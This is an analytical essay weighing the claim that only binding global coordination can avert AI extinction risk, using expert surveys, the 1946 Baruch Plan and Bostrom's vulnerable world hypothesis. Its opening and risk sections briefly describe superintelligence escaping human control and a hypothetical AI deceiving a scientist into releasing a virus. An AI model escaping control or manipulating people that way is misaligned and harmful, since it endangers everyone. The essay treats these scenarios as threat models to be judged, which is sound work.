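# One World coordination and AI extinction risk: the arguments for and against, and the tension between nationalism and globalisation

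## What the One World claim says and what it would need to be true

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but several companies are trying to build one. A number of researchers, including some at those companies, believe that it could escape human control and kill everyone. Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills all humans. A law in one country does not reach a laboratory in another, which raises the question of who could prevent extinction from AI. One answer is the One World claim, which holds that the only stable response is coordination binding every state capable of building dangerous AI. The name dates from 1946, when scientists responded to the atomic bomb by offering the public a choice between one world and none.

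Calls for coordination have recently come from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the top companies were gambling with humanity's future. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). But a person can want an international framework without accepting the One World claim, which includes the further belief that everything else would fail.

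### The argument in four premises

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come closest to stating the claim outright. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and they call a worldwide halt to frontier AI "the most credible path to avoiding human extinction". Laid out as an argument, the One World claim needs four premises:

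1. Sufficiently capable AI built anywhere could kill people everywhere.
2. If states stay free to choose, some state or firm will build it.
3. Only coordination binding all capable states can prevent this.
4. Such coordination is attainable and less dangerous than the risk.

Without the fourth premise, the other three amount to a forecast of disaster with no advice attached.

Premise 1 depends on the words "anywhere" and "everywhere". If a badly controlled system could harm only the country that built it, each country could protect itself with its own laws. The word "kill" also makes the premise harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe with billions of deaths would not be extinction if some people survived. Human populations live far apart and differ in how much they need modern infrastructure, so the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily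 mean extinction. Many alarming figures concern smaller catastrophes. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars would have counted as catastrophic.

Experts disagree about how software would kill the last survivors. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a superintelligent system tricking a scientist into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. They partly talk past each other, because Xing is describing how hard the task is, while Larsen assumes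 a system far better than people at hard tasks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raises an objection that is harder to answer: a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, and it is difficult to see what would disprove this one before the system exists.

Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25% in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial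 intelligence at 10%*, and in a separate tournament specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) differed about tenfold. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. When Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic experts, three mathematicians at Chalmers answered 60% to 80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, as Omni reports in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. All these figures are opinions rather than measurements, and only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement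 of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought that many questions presupposed the danger, as he told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Advocates also overstate the result, as Aaron Scher did in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) when he described it as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", although the question also covered disempowerment that would leave people alive.

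The disagreement weakens the case for premise 1 but strengthens the case for premise 2. A government certain that superintelligence would kill its own citizens would have little reason to build one. A government whose advisers put the risk at 1% might well accept that risk for the sake of medicine or military power. The number of actors matters too. If ten actors could build the system and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 35% (0.9^10). Real states don't decide independently, because they watch each other, so fear of a rival may lead them all to build, or a shared scare may lead them all to stop.

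Premise 3 is the most ambitious of the four because of the word "only". Even if coordination would work, the premise fails if anything else would too, so its defenders have to show that every alternative would fail. Barnett and Scher attempt much of this by grading a coordinated halt and three other futures on how much of each danger remains. One danger is lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a tyranny, that nobody can reverse.

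| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to superintelligence and then controls everyone else's AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments leave companies mostly alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

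The grades are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and even they grade a halt no better on lock-in than two of its rivals. The three alternatives are also not the only ones. Barnett and Scher consider heavy investment in defensive technology as well, but doubt it because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against. States might also spread safety rules by making them a condition of access to their markets. "Most credible path" is a comparison, so a person can think a halt is the best option without thinking it is the only one.

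Some alternatives to coordination turn out to require it. Mutual sabotage works only while each side can see the other's projects. Barnett and Scher suspect that this might take so much joint monitoring that the result would resemble the global off switch they favour. If so, the example supports premise 3.

It is also unclear whom an agreement would have to bind. Training a frontier system now takes many thousands of advanced chips, so few states can do it, but cheaper methods would allow more to. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how international a halt needs to be, and how soon. In a small Cybernews survey, which Alliancy describes in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% of 103 researchers named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. An agreement among governments deals with that danger only if each government can also police its own criminals and companies.

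### Three meanings of "stable"

The One World claim concerns stable responses, and people use the word in at least three ways.

An arrangement can be stable because no party gains by leaving it. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and it can still be bad. For example, an arms race can be an equilibrium if each side would lose by stopping alone.

An arrangement can also be stable because it survives shocks, such as a war, a change of government or a discovery that lets developers train dangerous systems on far fewer chips. Barnett and Scher worry that mutual sabotage might not survive such a discovery, because a project that needs few chips is hard to find and attack. The same discovery would also weaken a treaty that relied on counting chips.

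The third meaning is that the yearly risk of extinction stays low. Let *h* be the chance of extinction in any one year, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of surviving the first year is 1 − *h*, the chance of surviving two years is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and the chance of surviving *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*

With a risk of 0.5% a year and a period of 100 years, this is 0.995^100, or about 61%. A yearly risk that most people would ignore thus adds up to a 39% chance of extinction within a century. For any fixed *h* above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the period grows. If the risk varies from year to year, the chance of survival is the product of each year's chance, and it stays above zero in the long run only if the risk falls fast enough. Holding the risk at a steady low level therefore gives people time, but they have to use it to reduce the risk further. Barnett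 and Scher see their halt this way, as a pause of perhaps decades while researchers learn to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend.

The formula also shows why a risk estimate needs a time frame, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out. A 10% risk over ten years, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, is slightly more than 1% a year if spread evenly, and at that rate humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving a century. Irving's 50% has no stated period, so it can't be converted to an annual rate.

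An arrangement can easily be stable in one of these senses but not another. A treaty might keep the yearly risk tiny for twenty years while every member looks for a way out. The One World claim holds only if coordination is stable in all three senses and each alternative fails in at least one. A competent world tyranny could also be stable in all three senses, so stability does not show that an arrangement is good. This is why the claim also needs premise 4.

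### How much authority coordination requires

Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, describes an argument modelled on Thomas Hobbes, who held that life without a ruler would be nasty, brutish and short. In this argument, states without a common authority would race each other and neglect safety, so a power above them should rein them in. Coeckelbergh thinks the case for global governance doesn't need this argument. Global governance means rules and institutions that states share, with or without power to compel, and world government is only its most extreme form. Coeckelbergh notes that it can also take the form of agreements, councils or agencies.

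| Step | What states do | What it can compel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Pool findings about risks and incidents | Nothing | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Common standards | Agree on principles and apply them at home | Nothing directly, though reputation and markets exert pressure | UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| Verified treaty | Accept limits and let others check compliance (verification) | Disclosure and inspection, from states that have joined and not left | The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
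| Supranational authority | Accept a body's decisions even when they object | Compliance by all members, within the body's field | European Union law, including the AI Act |
| World government | Give up general powers and the means of force | Obedience everywhere and on any subject | None |

The One World claim is that coordination must be binding, so information sharing and common standards are not enough, though they may be useful. A verified treaty would be enough if every capable state joined and stayed. If one refuses, the members can tolerate the refusal, pay it to join or threaten it. Threatening it means exercising authority over a state that never consented. Barnett and Scher want a "collectively enforced" moratorium. Such enforcement tends to turn a treaty into a supranational authority, even if its founders don't call it one.

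Premise 4 gets harder to defend with each step down the table. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Coeckelbergh answers the charge of being unrealistic by pointing out that states already accept global rules for aviation and nuclear technology. These precedents are a little weak as support for a halt, because aviation rules help every country that has an airline and the nuclear rules let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas a halt would require the leaders in AI to give up their lead.

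The remedy could itself be dangerous. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that capture and centralised control of AI is the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI. Barnett and Scher concede that a government could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and they trust careful design and multilateral enforcement to limit this. But democracies that set up an enforcement authority today could turn authoritarian while they still control it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have turned authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

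### Nationalism and two kinds of globalism

There are at least three positions to distinguish, though politicians often present the choice as one between nationalism and globalism. AI nationalism is the policy of treating AI mainly as a source of national power and keeping ahead of other states or independent of them. President Donald Trump's emphasis on winning the AI race against China is an example. Political globalism favours authority above the level of states. Economic globalisation is the integration of markets across borders through trade, investment and shared supply chains.

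Political globalism and economic globalisation can conflict. A free trader may want chips, software and capital to cross every border and still reject any body that could tell a government what to build. Conversely, a worldwide halt to AI development might well reduce trade. Barnett and Scher ask, among other things, how governments could use controls on specialised chips to maintain a long moratorium, and a chip under such controls is no longer an ordinary good on an open market. Political globalists also need not hold the One World claim. Coeckelbergh defends global governance on grounds of justice, because national rules leave out people who live elsewhere, and says that his case does not depend on extinction risk.

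Nationalism can also end in a single world power. Barnett and Scher describe, and reject, an American race to superintelligence in which the winner could shut down every competing project and force other countries into a US-led regime. The result would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and most of the countries in it would never have agreed to it.

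## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if the rest of the world accepted an international authority over atomic energy. The talks failed and an arms race followed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI, because it is a rare case of influential people seriously considering giving up their country's monopoly on a powerful technology. It is also the nearest thing to a historical test of whether worldwide coordination is possible.

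### How "no defence" became American policy

Scientists began arguing for international control before anyone had tested a bomb. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Franklin Roosevelt of a future arms race and called international control the only solution. Two months later the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, just over four years after the first American one.

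In November 1945 scientists at Oak Ridge, a site of the wartime bomb project, said in a statement that other nations would get the bomb and that there was no defence against it. They wanted international control "with teeth in it", placed "above the sovereignty of nations". Inkstick's *The Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government* quotes the statement.

*One world or none* (Masters and Way, 1946), a collection of short essays, brought this case to the public. The New Press' *One World or None* lists Bohr, Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, among the contributors to a later edition. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) says the book was its first formal publication, cost a dollar and sold a hundred thousand copies. Time's *World War III Preview* reported the book's claim that one bomb exploding half a mile above Gramercy Park in Manhattan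 would kill 300,000 people.

An air force that shoots down nine bombers in ten can defeat a campaign of ordinary raids, but if each bomber carries an atomic bomb, the tenth still destroys a city. No country can make itself safe by defending its own borders, so it has to make sure that nobody attacks. The scientists concluded that this required a common authority, which is how "no defence" led to "one world". But a country that can't block an attack may still deter one by threatening to retaliate, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why such threats would eventually fail.

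Governments took up the idea quickly. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada said that international control of atomic energy was needed immediately. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations (UN) commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because it could veto any decision there. The American delegate to the commission was Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier. In his opening speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he presented the scientists' argument as American policy in almost the same words, telling the other members that "adequate defense does not exist" and asking for "an international law with teeth in it".

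### Three proposals

In March 1946, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out the detailed plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They were consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and they advised a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They thought it unrealistic to rely on a simple agreement against using atomic weapons, and they had little faith that adding inspectors would make one work (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

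Inspection is difficult because fuel for a power station and explosive for a bomb go through the same processes until a late stage, so an inspector who finds a plant has to guess what its owner intends. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. States could still build power stations and do peaceful research under licence.

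The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. They wanted its plants spread across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state could seize them all. The scheme's safety depended on advance warning. Baruch estimated that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch kept most of this but changed the enforcement. The report left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch called punishment the heart of the matter and wanted no great power to be able to veto it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also left mining and refining to private industry, and he acted partly out of vanity, refusing to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. Delegates applauded his speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

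Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty. It aimed to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). States would work out later how to check compliance.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | National governments |
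| Who punishes violators | Left open | The treaty's members, with no veto | Each state under its own law, with the veto kept in the Security Council |
| What happens early on | States reveal information about their atomic resources and facilities | A survey of the world's uranium and thorium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When American bombs go | At the end of a staged handover | Once the control system works | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

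### Why the order of steps mattered

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk. Each proposed a sequence of steps that would hurt the other more if the treaty collapsed halfway. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and its laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had inspected the Soviet project, which Joseph Stalin had turned into a crash programme in August 1945.

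Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, saw the problem from Moscow's side. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore. Baruch was asking the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the process. The Americans' reason was that they needed the bomb to deter an invasion, because their conventional forces were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

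Thorough inspections would also have given American war planners a list of targets in the Soviet Union. In the late 1940s, they knew so little about the country that they struggled to choose targets there. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a general obstacle to arms control, since monitoring open enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. They find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

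Soviet officials also doubted that the Authority would be neutral. Their scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn expected, with some reason, that it would be American in practice. Under Baruch's December proposals, which Gromyko sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), the UN commission itself would decide when each stage was complete. Ten of its twelve members would soon side with Washington, so a pro-American majority would have decided when the United States had to disarm. A state that expects to lose every vote in a supranational authority may see little difference between obeying the authority and obeying its rival.

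### The vote of December 1946

The commission adopted its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946) called the outcome a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. Gromyko had even accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

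This vote took place in the commission, where abstentions could not block the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place it in the Security Council and treat the two abstentions as an effective veto. The commission's report then had to go to the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. By early 1947, the plan had effectively failed.

Critics at the time thought Baruch had chosen the wrong issue to fight over. Wallace pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no United Nations vote could prevent it. A veto would have made little practical difference, but Baruch stressed the issue so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

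A better negotiator would probably not have succeeded. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* examines cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But his bomb programme continued, and the Wilson Center warns that his attention to the talks doesn't show that he wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

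They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They mention changes that might have altered the result, including Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power on both sides, and leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. The case is therefore strong evidence that a bold plan fails when neither side's leaders are willing to accept the sacrifices it requires, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if both sides were frightened enough to want one.

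Some people proposed to get control by force instead. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot argued that the United States should make Moscow choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic facilities bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually an advocate of peace, also called for threatening war. The United States never issued such an ultimatum. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its public was tired of fighting. But some supporters of one world were prepared to start a war to get it, and that danger should be included when judging whether coordination is safer than the risk it is meant to remove.

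### What eighty years of survival show

Neither "one world" nor "none" has come about so far. The American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, but no state has used an atomic weapon in war since 1945. Opponents of the One World claim can fairly say that its first version was wrong, or at least gave no date by which it would come true.

Deterrence is one explanation for the peace, and partial agreements may be another. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the IAEA as a much weaker body that carried out "partial measures". It checks civilian plants and accounts for nuclear material but doesn't own any, which is roughly the approach the consultants of 1946 had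 judged inadequate.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave the IAEA much more to inspect. Five states that had already tested weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them.

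Signore Galilei concludes that targeted, partial enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI cites the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and the later American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms as evidence that bitter rivals can still cooperate over threats to their existence. Both readings count against the One World claim, though neither shows that states can do without coordination. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds nearly every country but leaves the most dangerous ones with nuclear weapons.

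Defenders of the claim reply that survival proves little. By the survival formula, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war would still leave about a 45% chance of avoiding it for 80 years. A world that ran such a risk would have a good chance of looking just like this one. It helps to compare several possible risks:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of avoiding it for 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
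| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 1.7% |

The record is therefore good evidence against a high risk. Anyone who believed in 1946 that the yearly risk of nuclear war was 5% and would stay there should by now have serious doubts. But the record is only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1% over one of 1%, because eighty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at the lower figure. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favour the lower by about two to one. The difference matters because a steady risk of 1% would probably lead to nuclear war within the next century.

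Near misses suggest that the risk has not been negligible. On 9 November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live system. Satellites and radar showed no sign of missiles, so officers called off the alert. Declassified State Department records include a complaint from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and a memo in which an adviser, Marshall Shulman, told the secretary of state that such false alerts were not rare. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more of them. These incidents can support either side, because the equipment failed but the people checking it caught the errors. Nobody can confidently derive a yearly probability from them.

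Two cautions apply to the whole inference. Nuclear war might well leave survivors, so avoiding it for eighty years is better evidence about preventing war than about preventing extinction. Deterrence should also be compared with the world that the Baruch Plan would have produced, which would have had its own risks, such as a state seizing the plants on its territory or a war over punishing a violator. Deterrence may have been more dangerous than the plan, but its dangers alone don't establish this.

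### How closely AI resembles the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between nuclear technology and AI. The four that matter most here do not all support the same conclusion.

States can often detect each other's nuclear activity without permission, because tests and missile deployments are hard to hide. Even so, the first Soviet bomb surprised most American intelligence officers. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe judged that AI was more widely held than nuclear technology and had lower barriers to entry. That is less true of frontier systems, because they are trained on chips housed in large buildings. But a visitor can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. A similar difficulty led the consultants of 1946 to prefer ownership to inspection.

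Private ownership of AI makes an agreement harder to carry out. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so a government that signed a treaty could in principle shut down its own plants. Companies build most AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to push the science forward whatever governments do. An AI treaty would need domestic laws that companies obeyed. Private ownership also has a small advantage, since a government may find it easier to restrict a company's product than to give up its own weapon.

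Controlling a technology also means giving up more when it has civilian value. In 1946 nobody knew whether atomic energy would be worth much, and only a few places used it, whereas AI is already a major part of the economy. The planners hoped to separate good uses from bad by "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant adding another isotope (a variant of the same element) so the fuel would run a reactor but not explode. Critics attacked the idea within weeks, Baruch himself said the public overestimated it, and it never worked as hoped. AI has no dependable equivalent, because the general abilities that make a system useful can also make it dangerous.

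The last difference is that AI could endanger its own builder, which may make an agreement easier to reach than it was for the bomb. A stored bomb mainly threatens the enemy, so giving it up in 1946 meant giving up an advantage. A superintelligent system that escaped control would threaten its builder too, so a government convinced of the danger would have a reason to hold back even if its rivals did not. Convincing governments is difficult, however. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, while Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming".

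The same difference makes the nuclear record less reassuring, since a threat of retaliation can restrain a hostile government but can't prevent an accident. Extra warheads also add little to a state's security once it can strike back after being attacked. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a bigger lead in AI would stop being worth having.

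## Bostrom's argument that dangerous technology requires global governance

The scientists of 1946 wanted one world because of the atomic bomb. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends their argument to technologies that nobody has invented yet. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) had already described the kind of world order that could deal with such technologies.

### What counts as a singleton

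The agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land. A singleton could be, for example, a world government, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or a moral code that spread everywhere and was in everyone's interest to follow. All of them could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each has a reason not to.

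Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because there would be no better-run neighbour to overtake it or take in its refugees. He thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, mainly because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and regional alliances. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of sovereign states has risen since 1945 as empires broke up.

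### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones cause both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know that a bomb would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city. A ban on physics would have made people wonder what the secret was, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

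The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the urn contains at least one black ball. In the exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in this condition now, and it has three features:

1. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
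2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when they touch on states' vital security interests.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Either would be worse than anything in modern history but far short of extinction. Bostrom mentions but does not pursue a stricter version of the hypothesis, which concerns extinction and other permanent losses. Anyone who uses his paper to support the One World claim needs the stricter version, which is harder to establish.

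He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
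| Type-2b | A great many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

### Where an AI race fits

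In an endnote, Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a real-world example of a Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take bigger risks. Each developer therefore has a reason to risk a disaster that none of them wants.

He illustrates this kind of gamble with the wartime bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. If they had instead shown a 1% chance, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter, the project's leaders would have wanted the world to wait. But they might still have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

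Such a case differs from Type-0 only if the builders would have held back if they could have relied on each other to do the same. If they would have gone ahead anyway, the disaster came from a mistake about the risk. Global governance can end a race, but a world authority could make the same mistake, and then it would not protect people from the technology. This matters for AI because experts disagree widely about the danger. An authority whose advisers thought the risk was tiny might well approve superintelligence for the whole world.

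Bostrom recommends policing for Type-1 vulnerabilities because punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The police would have to stop every one of them in advance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious movements.

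Surveillance of this sort would do little about an AI race between states, because the dangerous actor would be the government that commands the police. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments with firm control at home. A race between states therefore needs an international remedy. Bostrom writes that the solution becomes "trivial" with effective global governance, because a global authority can forbid all states to use the technology destructively.

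Bostrom's argument is trivial largely because he defines global governance as the capacity to secure cooperation reliably, even when states have very strong incentives to cheat or stay out. Any institution with that capacity could stop an AI race, but it is hard to find a real institution that would have it. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 had a detailed design, and the Soviet Union still expected it to serve American interests.

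AI might also turn into a Type-1 danger. If anyone could train a dangerous system on a home computer, governments would have to police individuals as well as restrain each other, and one lax country could undo the work of the rest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) casts doubt on whether anyone could enforce global limits on AI without surveillance of all its uses. This objection applies more strongly to limits on how people use AI than to limits on training frontier systems, at least while training requires large data centres.

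### What Bostrom asserts and what he leaves open

Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for more policing and more global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He means a reason that other considerations can outweigh, and he offers no verdict on the overall balance. He discusses the danger of tyranny only briefly. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Some readers nevertheless take him to be campaigning for total surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, for example, says that he "argues for enlarged state capacity". Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, disagrees with parts of Bostrom's paper but defends it against critics who overlook its qualifications.

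Near the end, Bostrom says that fundamental changes in policing and governance "may be the only way" to achieve a general ability to stabilise civilisation. By "general" he means protection against every possible black ball, including ones that nobody has foreseen. Readers who overlook that word can understandably mistake this for the One World claim, but someone worried about a single known danger may need much less.

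The hypothesis also doesn't require a full singleton. An institution that could reliably settle the most dangerous disputes would not need to control taxes or land, or even be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower would be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. An American or Chinese nationalist could therefore accept the whole argument and conclude that their own country should win the race.

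### Three predicted routes to a world system of governance

Bostrom says little about how global governance might come about. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper for the Institute for Futures Studies, argues that some form of it will probably emerge within a few centuries if humanity survives. This is part of a larger argument that extinction risk, which Jebari and Adler think is unusually high now, will eventually fall and stay low. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level each century, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be 1 − (5/6)^10, or 84%.

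Jebari and Adler expect the risk to fall under global institutions that would greatly reduce war between states, settle disputes with an authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. These institutions could take the form of a world state or a voluntary union resembling the European Union. They expect such institutions to help with AI by ending the arms race between great powers and creating the trust that strict regulation needs. Their example of how rivalry undermines safety is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

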